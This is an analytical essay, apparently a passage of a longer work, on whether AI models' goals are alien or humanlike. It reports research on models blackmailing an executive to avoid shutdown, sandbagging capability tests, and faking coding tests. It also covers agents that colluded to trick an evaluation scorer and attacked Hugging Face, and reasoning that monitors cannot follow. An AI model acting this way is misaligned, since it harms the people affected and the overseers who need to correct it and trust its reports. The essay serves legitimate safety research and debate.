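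Other researchers doubt that the preferences are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), GPT-4o rated pairs of options about saving lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the questions.

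The bias could still be real despite their result. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that models deny ranking lives when asked directly, and post-training presumably encourages the denial. People who say that all lives count equally may also show a bias when forced to choose. But a bias that appears only when the model has no neutral option is poor evidence that the model is pursuing anything.

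The preferences a model appears to have also depend on the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a model that treated 100 lives in one region as equal to 100 in another when writing a news article might treat those 100 as equal to about 250 when writing a Reddit post.

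The models also compared 15 countries on six traits, including "vibes" and how democratic they are. Changing the task changed the ranking significantly in 37 percent of comparisons. These changes were most common for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 33 in 60 comparisons, and least common for the smallest Llama model, with 15. So a model can be more consistent than another within one setting and still vary more between settings.

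Trhlik and colleagues conclude that preferences belong to a model in a context rather than to the model itself. They varied the task instead of the persona because a model told to play a different person would obviously answer differently. But a model writing a video script in the first person may be guessing what the presenter would prefer. If so, the shifts in preference between tasks are evidence about the characters a model can play, and the model may or may not have preferences of its own.

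### Choosing a task and then doing it

A language model can say it prefers a parrot to a coffee mug without having to act on that preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required answers of the same length, models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

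In the second experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers scored the choices with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A gap of 600 points, about the usual distance between the most and least popular kinds of question, means that a model picks the favourite 97 percent of the time. Models preferred to explain concepts and avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. Some features of a question also made a difference across all the models:

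| Feature of the question | Effect on its rating |
|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 |
| High risk of harm | −120 |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 |
| Obscene | −463 |

Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, so the first two effects are unsurprising. Wang and colleagues call the third "covert sycophancy", because a model that avoids such questions never has to flatter anyone. They argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of the other preferences. For example, the models are averse to tedious work, even though developers often reward models for doing it. But human writing is full of complaints about tedious work, so pretraining could have produced this aversion even if post-training worked against it.

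The most popular questions were ones the researchers called "leisure" questions. To create them, the researchers let the models write whatever they liked, then wrote questions that would lead to similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these to all the kinds of questions that people had asked. The models may only be choosing questions whose answers they were already likely to write, so the preference may not reflect a wish for free time.

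Having to do the task also doesn't necessarily make the choice sincere. Having to sort 160 words would deter only someone who minds sorting words, and the experiment is partly meant to find out whether the models mind anything. Something stable must produce their consistent choices, but it could be a habit. Wang and colleagues carefully define a preference as a disposition to choose. To show that a model was pursuing leisure, researchers would have to block its access to the preferred questions and see whether it looked for another way to reach them.

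### Staged conflicts

A conflict gives a model a reason to work around an obstacle. In Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of June 2025, researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

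The researchers had given the model a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and had written that the executive wanted to change the company's direction. They then varied these details to find out what caused the blackmail. When its replacement would share the model's goal, models blackmailed less often, but models from every developer still sometimes did. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict over goals, harmful behaviour almost disappeared.

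The test setup partly supplied the models' motives. The instructions gave them one goal, and the emails contained both a threat and the means to resist it. The researchers acknowledged that they had left the models few other options and had placed the important facts conspicuously close together. A model trained on many thrillers might continue the story as a thriller would. But the instructions did not include self-preservation as a goal, and it had some effect on the models' behavior even without a conflict over goals.

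The motives were also humanlike. An employee who blackmails his boss to keep his job is a familiar character in fiction. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith reviewed cases of models deceiving people, resisting shutdown or trying to copy themselves elsewhere. He found that the models mostly did so for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing a task, staying harmless or following something in the prompt. A few may have wanted power or survival for its own sake. He had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

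It is less clear whether the models would do the same outside a test. In another version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was being tested. The model could be behaving better because it thinks it is being tested. The two groups of runs could also have differed in other ways, since the researchers did not control what the model believed.

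Staged conflicts have since become more varied. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. Helping with fraud and coaching whistleblowers suggest opposite attitudes to wrongdoing, so a single hidden aim is not the obvious explanation for all four.

### Two copies in conversation

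Researchers can also observe what a model does without a task. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, published in May 2025, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and let them talk freely. In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity, often with expressions of gratitude, Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or near-silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per transcript. Anthropic called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

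A slight leaning, rather than a strong desire, could produce this pattern, because it can grow as each copy responds to what the other has just written. If each turn made the conversation 20 percent more spiritual, it would be more than 200 times as spiritual after 30 turns. The two copies share the same leanings, so neither is likely to change the subject the way a bored person might.

Still, the pattern also appeared outside free conversation. In tests where one model had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 percent of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. A habit strong enough to displace a task is a little more like a goal, but the system card does not report that the models planned to reach the bliss state, protected it from interruption or gave up anything to get it.

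The content of these conversations is thoroughly human. People have written about unity, gratitude and silence for thousands of years, and the model's version resembles popular spirituality more than anything new. It is odd that two copies reached these topics so reliably, since two people talking freely would usually discuss something else. This reliability is better evidence that the model generalizes in an alien way than that it has an alien goal.

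### Odd wording in a model's reasoning

Language models produce some of their strangest text in the private reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. Developers train these models mainly on whether the answer succeeds. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model. The model used words such as "watchers", "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" in ways that no ordinary writer would, sometimes in long, barely grammatical passages.

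Carlsmith says these passages give him a "fairly creepy" impression of an alien mind, but he considers their interpretation an open question. Such wording can arise without the model having a strange aim. If training rewards correct answers and mostly ignores how the reasoning is worded, a word can drift from its usual meaning as long as it still helps the model reach the answer. People's private notes also become hard for others to read, though usually because they leave words out.

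The actions of o3 often made its aims clear. In one test, it found a document saying that the developers would not deploy a model that did too well on chemistry questions, and it deliberately got some wrong. Even if the meaning of "watchers" in its reasoning is unclear, the behavior is easy to understand, because a person might also hide an ability to avoid an unwelcome consequence.

To find out whether the wording matters, researchers could replace "watchers" with "evaluators" in the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the model behaved the same way, the odd word was probably a label for an ordinary concept. If no replacement preserved the behaviour, the word might express an alien representation, but connecting that representation to a goal would require more evidence.

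Neither odd nor clear wording is a reliable guide to a model's aims. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was clear but wrong. Odd wording is a bigger problem for monitoring, because a developer who can't follow a model's reasoning may miss an ordinary plan to cheat.

The same project shows how hard it is to test for goals, even after successful training. OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 against covert misbehaviour, and the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing tests.

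### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had staged this conflict, and the agents left an unusually full record of their stated reasons in their messages to one another on a shared message board. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They described it in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

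The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of security challenges with an automatic scorer. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, much of their discussion was about how to pass "impossible" challenges by tricking this scorer. METR concluded that the attack grew out of that effort. The attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. One agent called what another was doing malicious and decided to avoid it.

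Redwood Research notes that nearly all the data came from one week, July 7 to 13, though the agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigators also relied partly on what the agents wrote, which may not reveal what caused their actions. Still, a model's stated reason is more credible when many agents act on it for days than when one model gives it in answer to a question.

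METR's finding is consistent with several explanations. The agents may have wanted a high score for its own sake. They may have wanted to complete the challenges and treated the scorer as the authority on whether they had. Or they may have continued a habit that had been rewarded in training, without representing any score as a goal. Researchers could test these explanations by giving agents similar challenges and telling them either that the scorer was broken, that a person would judge the work, or that nobody would record the result. An agent that wanted the score should lose interest in the last case, while one that wanted to solve the problem should keep working on it.

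What most separates these agents from people who chase scores is how little else seems to have restrained most of them. Students cheat in exams, and employees meet sales targets in ways that hurt the company. People usually want the score because it leads to a degree, a bonus or admiration. Wanting a score when nothing follows from it is less familiar, though people also spend years improving their results in video games. But a person who cared about a test score would normally care about other things too, such as staying out of prison, and would stop well before attacking another company.

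The agents' behavior is therefore better described as "unintended but recognizable" than as "alien". OpenAI did not want its agents to pursue the scorer in a way that harmed Hugging Face, but anyone who has taken an exam can understand why they did. The incident also fits item 18 of the 2022 list, on systems that raise their reward by deceiving whoever gives it, and that item does not depend on item 33.

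The incident fits item 16 less well, because Yudkowsky does not expect a system trained to score well to want the score itself. If the agents valued the score, their goals ended up closer to what they were trained for than people's goals are to maximizing genetic fitness. That would make it easier to predict what models will want, but it would be bad for safety if the score is a poor stand-in for what developers want.

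The danger of score-seeking depends on its scope. An agent that cares only about its score on the present task is easy to satisfy. Developers can give it a high score as long as it behaves, so it has little reason to take a large risk for one. An agent that wants to secure the highest possible score forever might have a reason to take control of whoever does the scoring. The behavior seen in July could have come from either kind of agent.

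### The character and the shoggoth

The results so far don't show whose goals researchers are measuring, since each persona a model can play has different aims. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the persona account of emergent misalignment to AI assistants in general. It proposes that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the model learned in pretraining. On this account, people who use Claude or ChatGPT are dealing mainly with that character, whose traits largely determine what the system does.

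The opposing view likens the underlying network to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. Drawings that circulate among AI researchers show a shoggoth holding up a smiling mask, which represents the Assistant. On this view, the network has goals of its own, which could be alien, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. In unusual circumstances, the network might stop playing the Assistant and pursue those goals openly.

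Marks and colleagues place several other views between or beside these. The operating-system view is the furthest from the shoggoth. It holds that the network is a neutral engine that simulates the Assistant and has no goals of its own, just as the laws of physics have none. The router view is in the middle. On this view, a system trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character holds a given user's attention, although none of the characters wants to hold it. The system as a whole would then have a drive that no character has, but the drive would be simple and developers could predict it from the training. The network might also simulate another humanlike character who plays the Assistant, or a story in which a helpful assistant gradually goes bad without planning to.

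| View | Source of the goals | Expected misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The Assistant character | Familiar vices, such as ambition or resentment |
| Router | The character, plus a simple rule for choosing characters | Locally humanlike, but serving whatever training rewarded |
| Shoggoth | The network beneath the character | Possibly alien, and hard to predict from the character |

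Much of the behaviour Marks and colleagues describe favours the persona account. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. No developer would train a model to say these things, but they make sense if the network builds the Assistant out of human characters.

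A model can express an inhuman goal because of what people have written. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model finish. The completed text gave the goal as making paperclips, which would be the textbook alien goal if taken literally. But Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's training would naturally lead to this goal. They suggest that the network produced this answer because people so often write about AIs that want paperclips.

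Researchers have also looked inside the networks and found that models use many of the same features to represent the Assistant and the characters in their training text. Changing those features changes how the Assistant behaves, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. In one study, fewer than 1 percent of features were specific to the post-trained model. But Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

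Strange mistakes are weaker evidence against the persona account than they seem. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". An author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong, and the mistake comes from the author's ignorance rather than a secret aim. Marks and colleagues explain many of the models' odd errors the same way, as limits of the model writing the persona. This is reasonable, but it makes their account harder to refute. If they can attribute any inhuman mistake to those limits, only inhuman behaviour that is competent and purposeful would count against the account.

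The researchers used a coin-flip experiment to look for preferences outside the Assistant's voice. They wrote a user's message that described two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, and said a coin would decide between them. They stopped the message just before the result and had the network continue it. In one version, heads meant a harmless problem about dice and tails meant a harmful program. The network wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The bias toward the preferred task appeared across 50 versions. Before post-training, the network usually gave each result about a 50 percent chance.

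A pure simulator should have predicted a fair coin, so the experiment counts against the strictest operating-system view. It is much weaker evidence for the shoggoth, a hidden agent with goals of its own, because the observed preference matches the Assistant's. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may affect how the network writes other characters, or the network may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The evidence for a hidden agent would be much stronger if the network steered many different characters towards an outcome that the Assistant does not want.

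Marks and colleagues also examined text that the network writes outside conversations. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem but left out the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file. If a strongly goal-directed agent lay beneath the persona, one might expect such text to show some sign of its goals. Marks and colleagues usually see none, though they don't think their observations settle the matter.

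The score-seeking agents are a harder case for the persona account. It can describe them as characters who cheat, and their messages to one another can be read that way. But the router view explains the behaviour at least as well, since training on scores could favour whichever character gets points. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by checking whether the same agents cheat in unrelated parts of their work. A dishonest character should be dishonest there too, while a rule learned from scored tasks should mostly appear where there is a score.

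The persona account may also weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results. This training can create goal-directed behaviour without human characters to imitate, as it did when programs such as AlphaZero learned to pursue a win. Marks and colleagues think language models mostly reuse the characters they already have, because this is an easier way to satisfy post-training. They report that the persona account did not seem to predict behaviour any worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. But they expect still larger amounts to give other kinds of agency more opportunity to develop, particularly if developers train models for work unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

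A patient shoggoth could pass most of these tests by behaving like the Assistant until it had something to gain. No record of good behaviour can rule this out, for a model or a person, but a hypothesis that fits every observation gets no support from any of them. The shoggoth view becomes testable if it includes a claim about where in the network the hidden agent does its planning. An agent that constantly checks whether to keep pretending must use some of the network's computation, and interpretability researchers could look for that computation and see what happens when they remove it.

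## How evidence about one meaning gets counted for another

In arguments about AI risk, people often treat a model's behaviour as evidence of its goals, though behaviour rarely settles what those goals are. They make similar jumps between the other senses of "alien", finding that a model is strange, or humanlike, in one sense and concluding that it is so in another. This step needs a linking premise, an extra assumption that connects the two senses. Some linking premises are reasonable, but people seldom state them. The exchanges below are only examples, and how often people make this mistake is unknown.

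### Six incidents and two theories

On the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They agree that AIs are helpful to most users most of the time. But an AI that deeply wants to help would behave well in ordinary cases, and so would an AI with stranger drives that usually happen to coincide with helping. They therefore look at unusual cases, and list six:

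- An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person to avoid an update, or at least acted as though they were.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked tests on hard coding problems. One user reported that it apologized when he caught it, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
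- Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". They contrast this theory with the view that it is easy to make AIs nice, and the cases do count against that view, since no developer wanted this behavior. But the models may instead have picked up familiar, unwanted motives, which would explain blackmail, cheating and flattery at least as well as alien drives would.

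Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the delusions at most length. A chatbot will readily say that encouraging a delusion is harmful, and then encourage one. They take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendliness is without acting on it. This inference is sound, and it doesn't require the AI to be alien, because people also do things they know to be wrong. They offer several guesses about why chatbots do this. A model might lose access to what it knows six hours into a conversation, or it might pursue a certain kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat rhythm in the user's replies. They think the most likely explanation is a mixture too peculiar for anyone to guess, but admit that "we can only speculate". Of the three specific guesses, only the upbeat rhythm would be really strange, since losing access involves no bad goal and salesmen also pursue user satisfaction. We can't tell from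 the incidents which explanation is right.

### Gibberish, false memories and a box in Minecraft

Yudkowsky and Soares then describe bizarre drives as a special case of a larger phenomenon, that AIs have "strikingly inhuman psychologies". Their examples include conversations between models that turn into gibberish, hallucinations (falsehoods that models invent), and jailbreaks (inputs that people write to make a model break its rules).

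Evidence of alien generalization is not automatically evidence of alien goals, which are a special case of it. A successful jailbreak shows that a model's good behaviour fails on some unusual inputs, much as an altered photograph can fool a classifier. That is alien generalization if the same trick would not have fooled a person, but it doesn't show whether the model was pursuing a goal.

Some of the examples are strange only because a machine produced them. One model said it had hunger pangs, and Grok described a holiday with its ex-wife. These are ordinary things for a person to say, and a network that builds its character out of human characters could easily say them too. They are therefore better evidence for the persona account than for an inhuman psychology.

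In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled other Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. Protecting people is a familiar aim, but few people would pursue it this way. The model's concept of protection may have differed from ours, or it may have overlooked that players want to move around. Either way, a powerful AI that protected people like this would be dangerous, even though its goal sounds humanlike and even kind.

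According to Yudkowsky and Soares, GPT-5 writes terrible passages that other language models rate highly. If models share a standard of good writing that people don't, their judgments generalize in an alien way, and the standard might be an alien representation. Training a model on other models' ratings could also affect its goals, because it might learn to write to that standard. Researchers could test whether a model pursues the standard for its own sake by making it choose between meeting the standard and pleasing its readers.

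### The reply that the incidents are human

In November 2025, three founders of the AI company Mechanize responded to the list. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that all six behaviours are "distinctly human, not alien". They point out that Hitler was a real person and was wildly antisemitic. They think that every item fits a "human drives" theory better than an alien one, and that the list therefore supports the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

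They are right that the behaviour is familiar, but a humanlike failing is still not an intended goal, and AIs with human drives could still be very dangerous. One reader of their essay calls the whole argument about alien preferences a red herring because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster.

Barnett and colleagues accept that the behaviour is harmful but reply that it is rare, just as most people are not wildly antisemitic. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent. They argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, then superintelligent AIs that were morally similar to humans should be too.

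That conclusion requires moral similarity to reasonably decent people, which a list of human vices cannot establish, so it depends mostly on the behaviour being rare. But rarity means something different for a model than for a population. If one person in a thousand is violent, the other 999 are still peaceful. If a model behaves violently in one conversation in a thousand, every copy has the same weights and might do the same in that conversation, so an unusual situation that reached all the copies at once could make them all fail.

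S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reprinted the essay with replies to each part. One reply concerns the instructions that allegedly caused the Grok incident, which were to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Nobody was trying to jailbreak the model. S.K. points out that almost no ordinary person given these instructions would respond by playing MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues and S.K. can both be right, because they describe the human content of Grok's remarks and S.K. describes the nonhuman way Grok generalized from a small instruction.

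S.K. also argues that there is at least one alien drive. GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. connects this with the "spiritual bliss" conversations between copies of Claude. Sending users to Reddit is a little more like pursuing a goal than talking about spirals is, because it affects something outside the conversation. But S.K. does not report whether the persona tried another approach when users refused, and people's difficulty in explaining a habit is not evidence that it is a goal.

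S.K.'s other reply is stronger because in it S.K. grants that the drives are human. S.K. writes that alignment might then be no easier than preventing the Germans from endorsing Nazism.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that training gives developers fairly predictable control. Natural selection could act only on genes, they say, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network, so it resembles learning during a person's life more than evolution. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too. S.K. objects that people have affairs despite having learned to condemn them. Upbringing may predict opinions better than conduct, and chatbots show a similar gap when they condemn encouraging delusions and then encourage them. The objection has limits because developers train a model's conduct as well as its opinions, though only in the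 situations that training covers.

Finally, Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reasoning in a way that would make anyone look sinister. Yudkowsky and Soares write that many goals could lead an AI to play a nice character, and that most of these goals would have terrible results if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

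They are right that we can learn little from the number of possible goals, because training may make a few of them far more likely than the rest. The coworker comparison is less convincing as a reason to trust AI. People trust the coworker because they have known many others like him, and hardly any were poisoners. The two sides disagree about whether an AI is enough like those people for that experience to apply.

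### From shared representations to "not alien at all"

In another exchange, a commenter on the LessWrong post *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which gives a shorter version of the case in Yudkowsky's 2022 list, argues that language models learn much as the brain's cortex does, arrive at the same internal representations and acquire the same biases and limitations. The commenter concludes that the models are "extremely human, not alien at all".

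Most of the evidence for this concerns representations, while "not alien at all" covers all four senses. But the commenter immediately adds that this doesn't automatically make models safe, and later explains that two agents could share the same model of the world, have different rewards and end up killing each other. People are not aligned with one another by default either. The commenter therefore avoids the most serious mistake, inferring good goals from shared concepts, but someone who remembered only "not alien at all" could easily make it.

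The commenter draws a narrower, hopeful conclusion that a model can pick up some human values from human writing, since it contains plans and value judgments, and that developers can influence which ones by choosing the text. This is plausible, though a model may learn about a value without adopting it.

A second commenter objects that the argument proves too much. It relies partly on the claim that models resemble people because both learn from similar data by trying to predict it. But a Solomonoff inductor, an imaginary predictor with unlimited computing power, could learn from the same data as a person in the same way. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives each a weight of 2^(−length), so shorter programs count more. Nobody would expect its inner workings to resemble a brain. The commenter concludes that one has to examine the concepts inside a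 system and check whether people have counterparts.

The first commenter replies that such a predictor would in effect recreate human brains, because it would simulate whole worlds with people in them. The second answers that a system's model of the world can include humans without those humans writing the system's plans. This seems right, since a detective may understand a murderer's reasoning and use that understanding to catch him. Still, no one can build a Solomonoff inductor, and real networks have to take shortcuts. The example refutes the general inference from shared data to shared thinking, but language models could still resemble people.

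Neuroscientists have begun to treat representations and procedures as separate questions. Earlier studies had found that language models' representations partly match the brain's. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models and brains also go through a similar sequence of computations. They compared 17 language models with recordings of brain activity over time in people listening to ten hours of an audiobook, and concluded that larger models with more context follow a path more like the brain's.

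This supports a claim about algorithms better than an inference from representations does. But it concerns how people and models process language, which is only part of human thought. Similar processing also doesn't imply similar preferences, since two people can follow a story in much the same way and disagree about whether the villain should win.

### From different mechanisms to an inhuman mind

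Another LessWrong post argues in the opposite direction, mainly claiming that a system can predict something well without working like the thing it predicts. For example, a programmer can often predict what a short Python program will print by thinking through what each line does. The computer gets the same result by translating the program into machine instructions and executing them one at a time. Similarly, a language model might predict what people write without thinking as they do.

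According to the post, shared mistakes are also poor evidence of shared thinking. If a model and a person are about equally good at a task, they will both get some answers wrong, and there are many ways to reach a wrong answer.

This is a good argument against inferring a humanlike algorithm from humanlike text. But the author also claims that current models' thinking does not appear humanlike, which the argument does not establish. If a human procedure and a strange one could both produce the same text, the text is not evidence for one over the other. The author acknowledges that the thought experiments are not definitive. The post also covers only how a model predicts the next few words, not models that write out a chain of reasoning. A model might choose each word in a strange way and still work through a problem in steps that people would recognize.

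One commenter thinks the post should have compared the model with a large group of experienced programmers making snap judgments, rather than with a person who carefully works out a probability for every possible next word. The commenter writes that GPT-4 plays chess more like a slightly drunk, blindfolded grandmaster who is short of time than like a novice who is concentrating. The commenter suggests training people and a model to predict the same sequence and checking whether they make the same kinds of mistakes. The post's author finds the idea interesting but doubts that any comparison of mistakes would be convincing without also examining the mechanism.

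Loo and colleagues' experiment with made-up words was fairly close to this proposal and left the same doubt, because a model matched people's mistakes but no one knew how. Researchers who traced the mechanism in Claude found an unfamiliar method for addition and a familiar one for finding the capital of Texas. Models seem to think like people in some cases but not in others.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith warns against drawing any conclusions about an AI's motives from its mechanisms. An AI's behaviour may come from a messy tangle of circuits, but so does a person's, and the fact that the AI's circuits work differently isn't enough to show that its motives are alien. He thinks we should look instead at how the whole system behaves and whether it departs from human behaviour in catastrophic ways. This is sensible advice about motives, but the circuits still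 matter to someone who wants to read the system's plans.

### Which inferences work

The table lists the main inferences between senses, with the linking premise each one needs.

| Evidence | Conclusion | Linking premise | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike representation | An intended goal is easier to learn | Training tends to build goals out of concepts the system already has | Reasonable |
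| Humanlike representation | The system has the intended goal | A system that understands what people want also wants it | Poor, since swindlers understand honesty |
| Humanlike representation | Humanlike algorithm | Systems that represent things alike also process them alike | Poor, since Llama has a circle of months but does not add on it |
| Alien representation | Inspection is less reliable | Inspectors can recognize only thoughts they can translate | Good |
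| Alien representation | Alien goal | The strange concept defines what the system pursues | Needs separate evidence |
| Alien algorithm | Alien generalization | The procedure matches human answers only on familiar inputs | Varies, and fails for modular addition |
| Alien generalization | Good behaviour may not last | Dangerous situations resemble the inputs that cause odd behaviour | Plausible but uncertain |
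| Alien generalization | Alien goal | The odd behaviour serves an aim and is not just a mistake | Poor without further tests |
| Humanlike misconduct | Humanlike goal | The motive that seems to explain the behaviour really causes it | Plausible if the persona account is right |
| Humanlike goal | Safe goal | The motive is a good one and stays good when the system gains power | Poor |

Shared concepts make an intended goal easier to learn because training only has to pick out a concept that the model already has. They also make human vices easier to learn. The experiments with insecure code suggest that a small amount of bad training can cause a model to act like a kind of villain it could already imitate.

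Alien concepts weaken inspection. Suppose researchers use human-labelled examples to build a detector for plans to deceive people. If the model represents such a plan in terms that none of the examples share, the detector may miss it.

Even careful writers can switch between senses of "alien" without noticing. By Carlsmith's usual definition, humanlike motives only have to be made of human concepts, so even a paperclip maximizer can have them. But he also writes that generalizing good behaviour to new situations is effectively what being humanlike "consists in", and he thinks the ease of getting good behaviour from present models is in tension with the view that AI cognition is extremely alien. His example of "schmonesty" shows that human concepts and good behaviour are separate, since an AI with an unfamiliar concept could act honestly in every case anyone had tested. Good behaviour in new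 situations is evidence against alien generalization, but it is evidence against alien concepts only if such concepts would probably have caused visible trouble by now.

Any conclusion about superintelligence also needs the premise that future systems will resemble present ones. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* rejects this premise, arguing that nobody would study hand-written computer opponents from 2000s video games, or programs that recognized handwritten digits in the 2010s, and claim to have learned which algorithms language models use. If this is right, it undermines reassuring and alarming evidence equally. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, writing that it would be a mistake to confidently assume that lessons from language models carry over to superintelligence. That uncertainty limits what they can conclude from their six incidents. It also limits the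 argument by Barnett and colleagues that AI can be made safe step by step because language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

### How far a belief should move

Even a true linking premise may justify only a small change in belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the size of that change. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has the goals its developers intended. Researchers then find that it has humanlike concepts. Suppose this finding was 90 percent likely if the goals are as intended, and 80 percent likely if they are not, because a model needs human concepts to predict human writing whatever it wants. The new probability of intended goals is

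(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

So the belief rises from 50 percent to about 53 percent. A finding that the model lacked humanlike concepts would have been more surprising and more informative, lowering the belief to 0.05 / 0.15, or about 33 percent.

Ten studies of a model's concepts are not ten independent pieces of evidence about its goals. They can only make us surer that the concepts are humanlike, and in this example someone who was completely certain of that should still be only 53 percent confident that the model has the intended goals. Ten independent findings that each favoured intended goals by the same ratio of 0.9 to 0.8 would raise that confidence to about 76 percent.

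The same method helps with the six incidents. The AI's goals could be intended, unintended but humanlike, or alien. In a hypothetical example, each possibility starts with a probability of one third. Incidents like these would be 10 percent likely if the goals were intended, 60 percent if they were unintended but humanlike, and 40 percent if they were alien.

| Goals | Before | Chance of such incidents | After |
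|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| Unintended but humanlike | 33% | 60% | 55% |
| Alien | 33% | 40% | 36% |

On these numbers, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the incidents count heavily against the view that developers get what they want. Barnett and colleagues are right that the incidents favour human drives over alien ones, but wrong that they support the opposite of the alien theory. The incidents mostly lowered the probability of intended goals, and raised the probability of both human drives and, slightly, alien goals.

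### Counting failures but not successes

Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often treat the threats and declarations of love that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made in 2023 as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat the scarcity of such incidents as evidence that it is easy. He allows that someone might use the incidents only to illustrate a view they already held, but argues that anyone who counts them as evidence should also count the cases where AIs behave well.

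This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a staged test has a 60 percent chance of producing blackmail if alignment is hard and a 20 percent chance if it is easy. Someone who is 50 percent confident that alignment is hard should move to 75 percent if the model blackmails anyone. Someone who accepts that increase must also accept a decrease from 50 to 33 percent if it blackmails no one.

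Good behaviour is evidence that alignment is easy only if it would be less likely were alignment hard. Suppose a chatbot has a 99 percent chance of being polite about a recipe if alignment is easy and a 97 percent chance if it is hard. A polite answer then lowers the probability that alignment is hard only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. The commenter on Carlsmith's essay who imagined an AI that behaves well until it can escape control defends Yudkowsky and Soares along these lines, saying that on their view an AI that is nice in new circumstances provides little evidence that alignment is easy.

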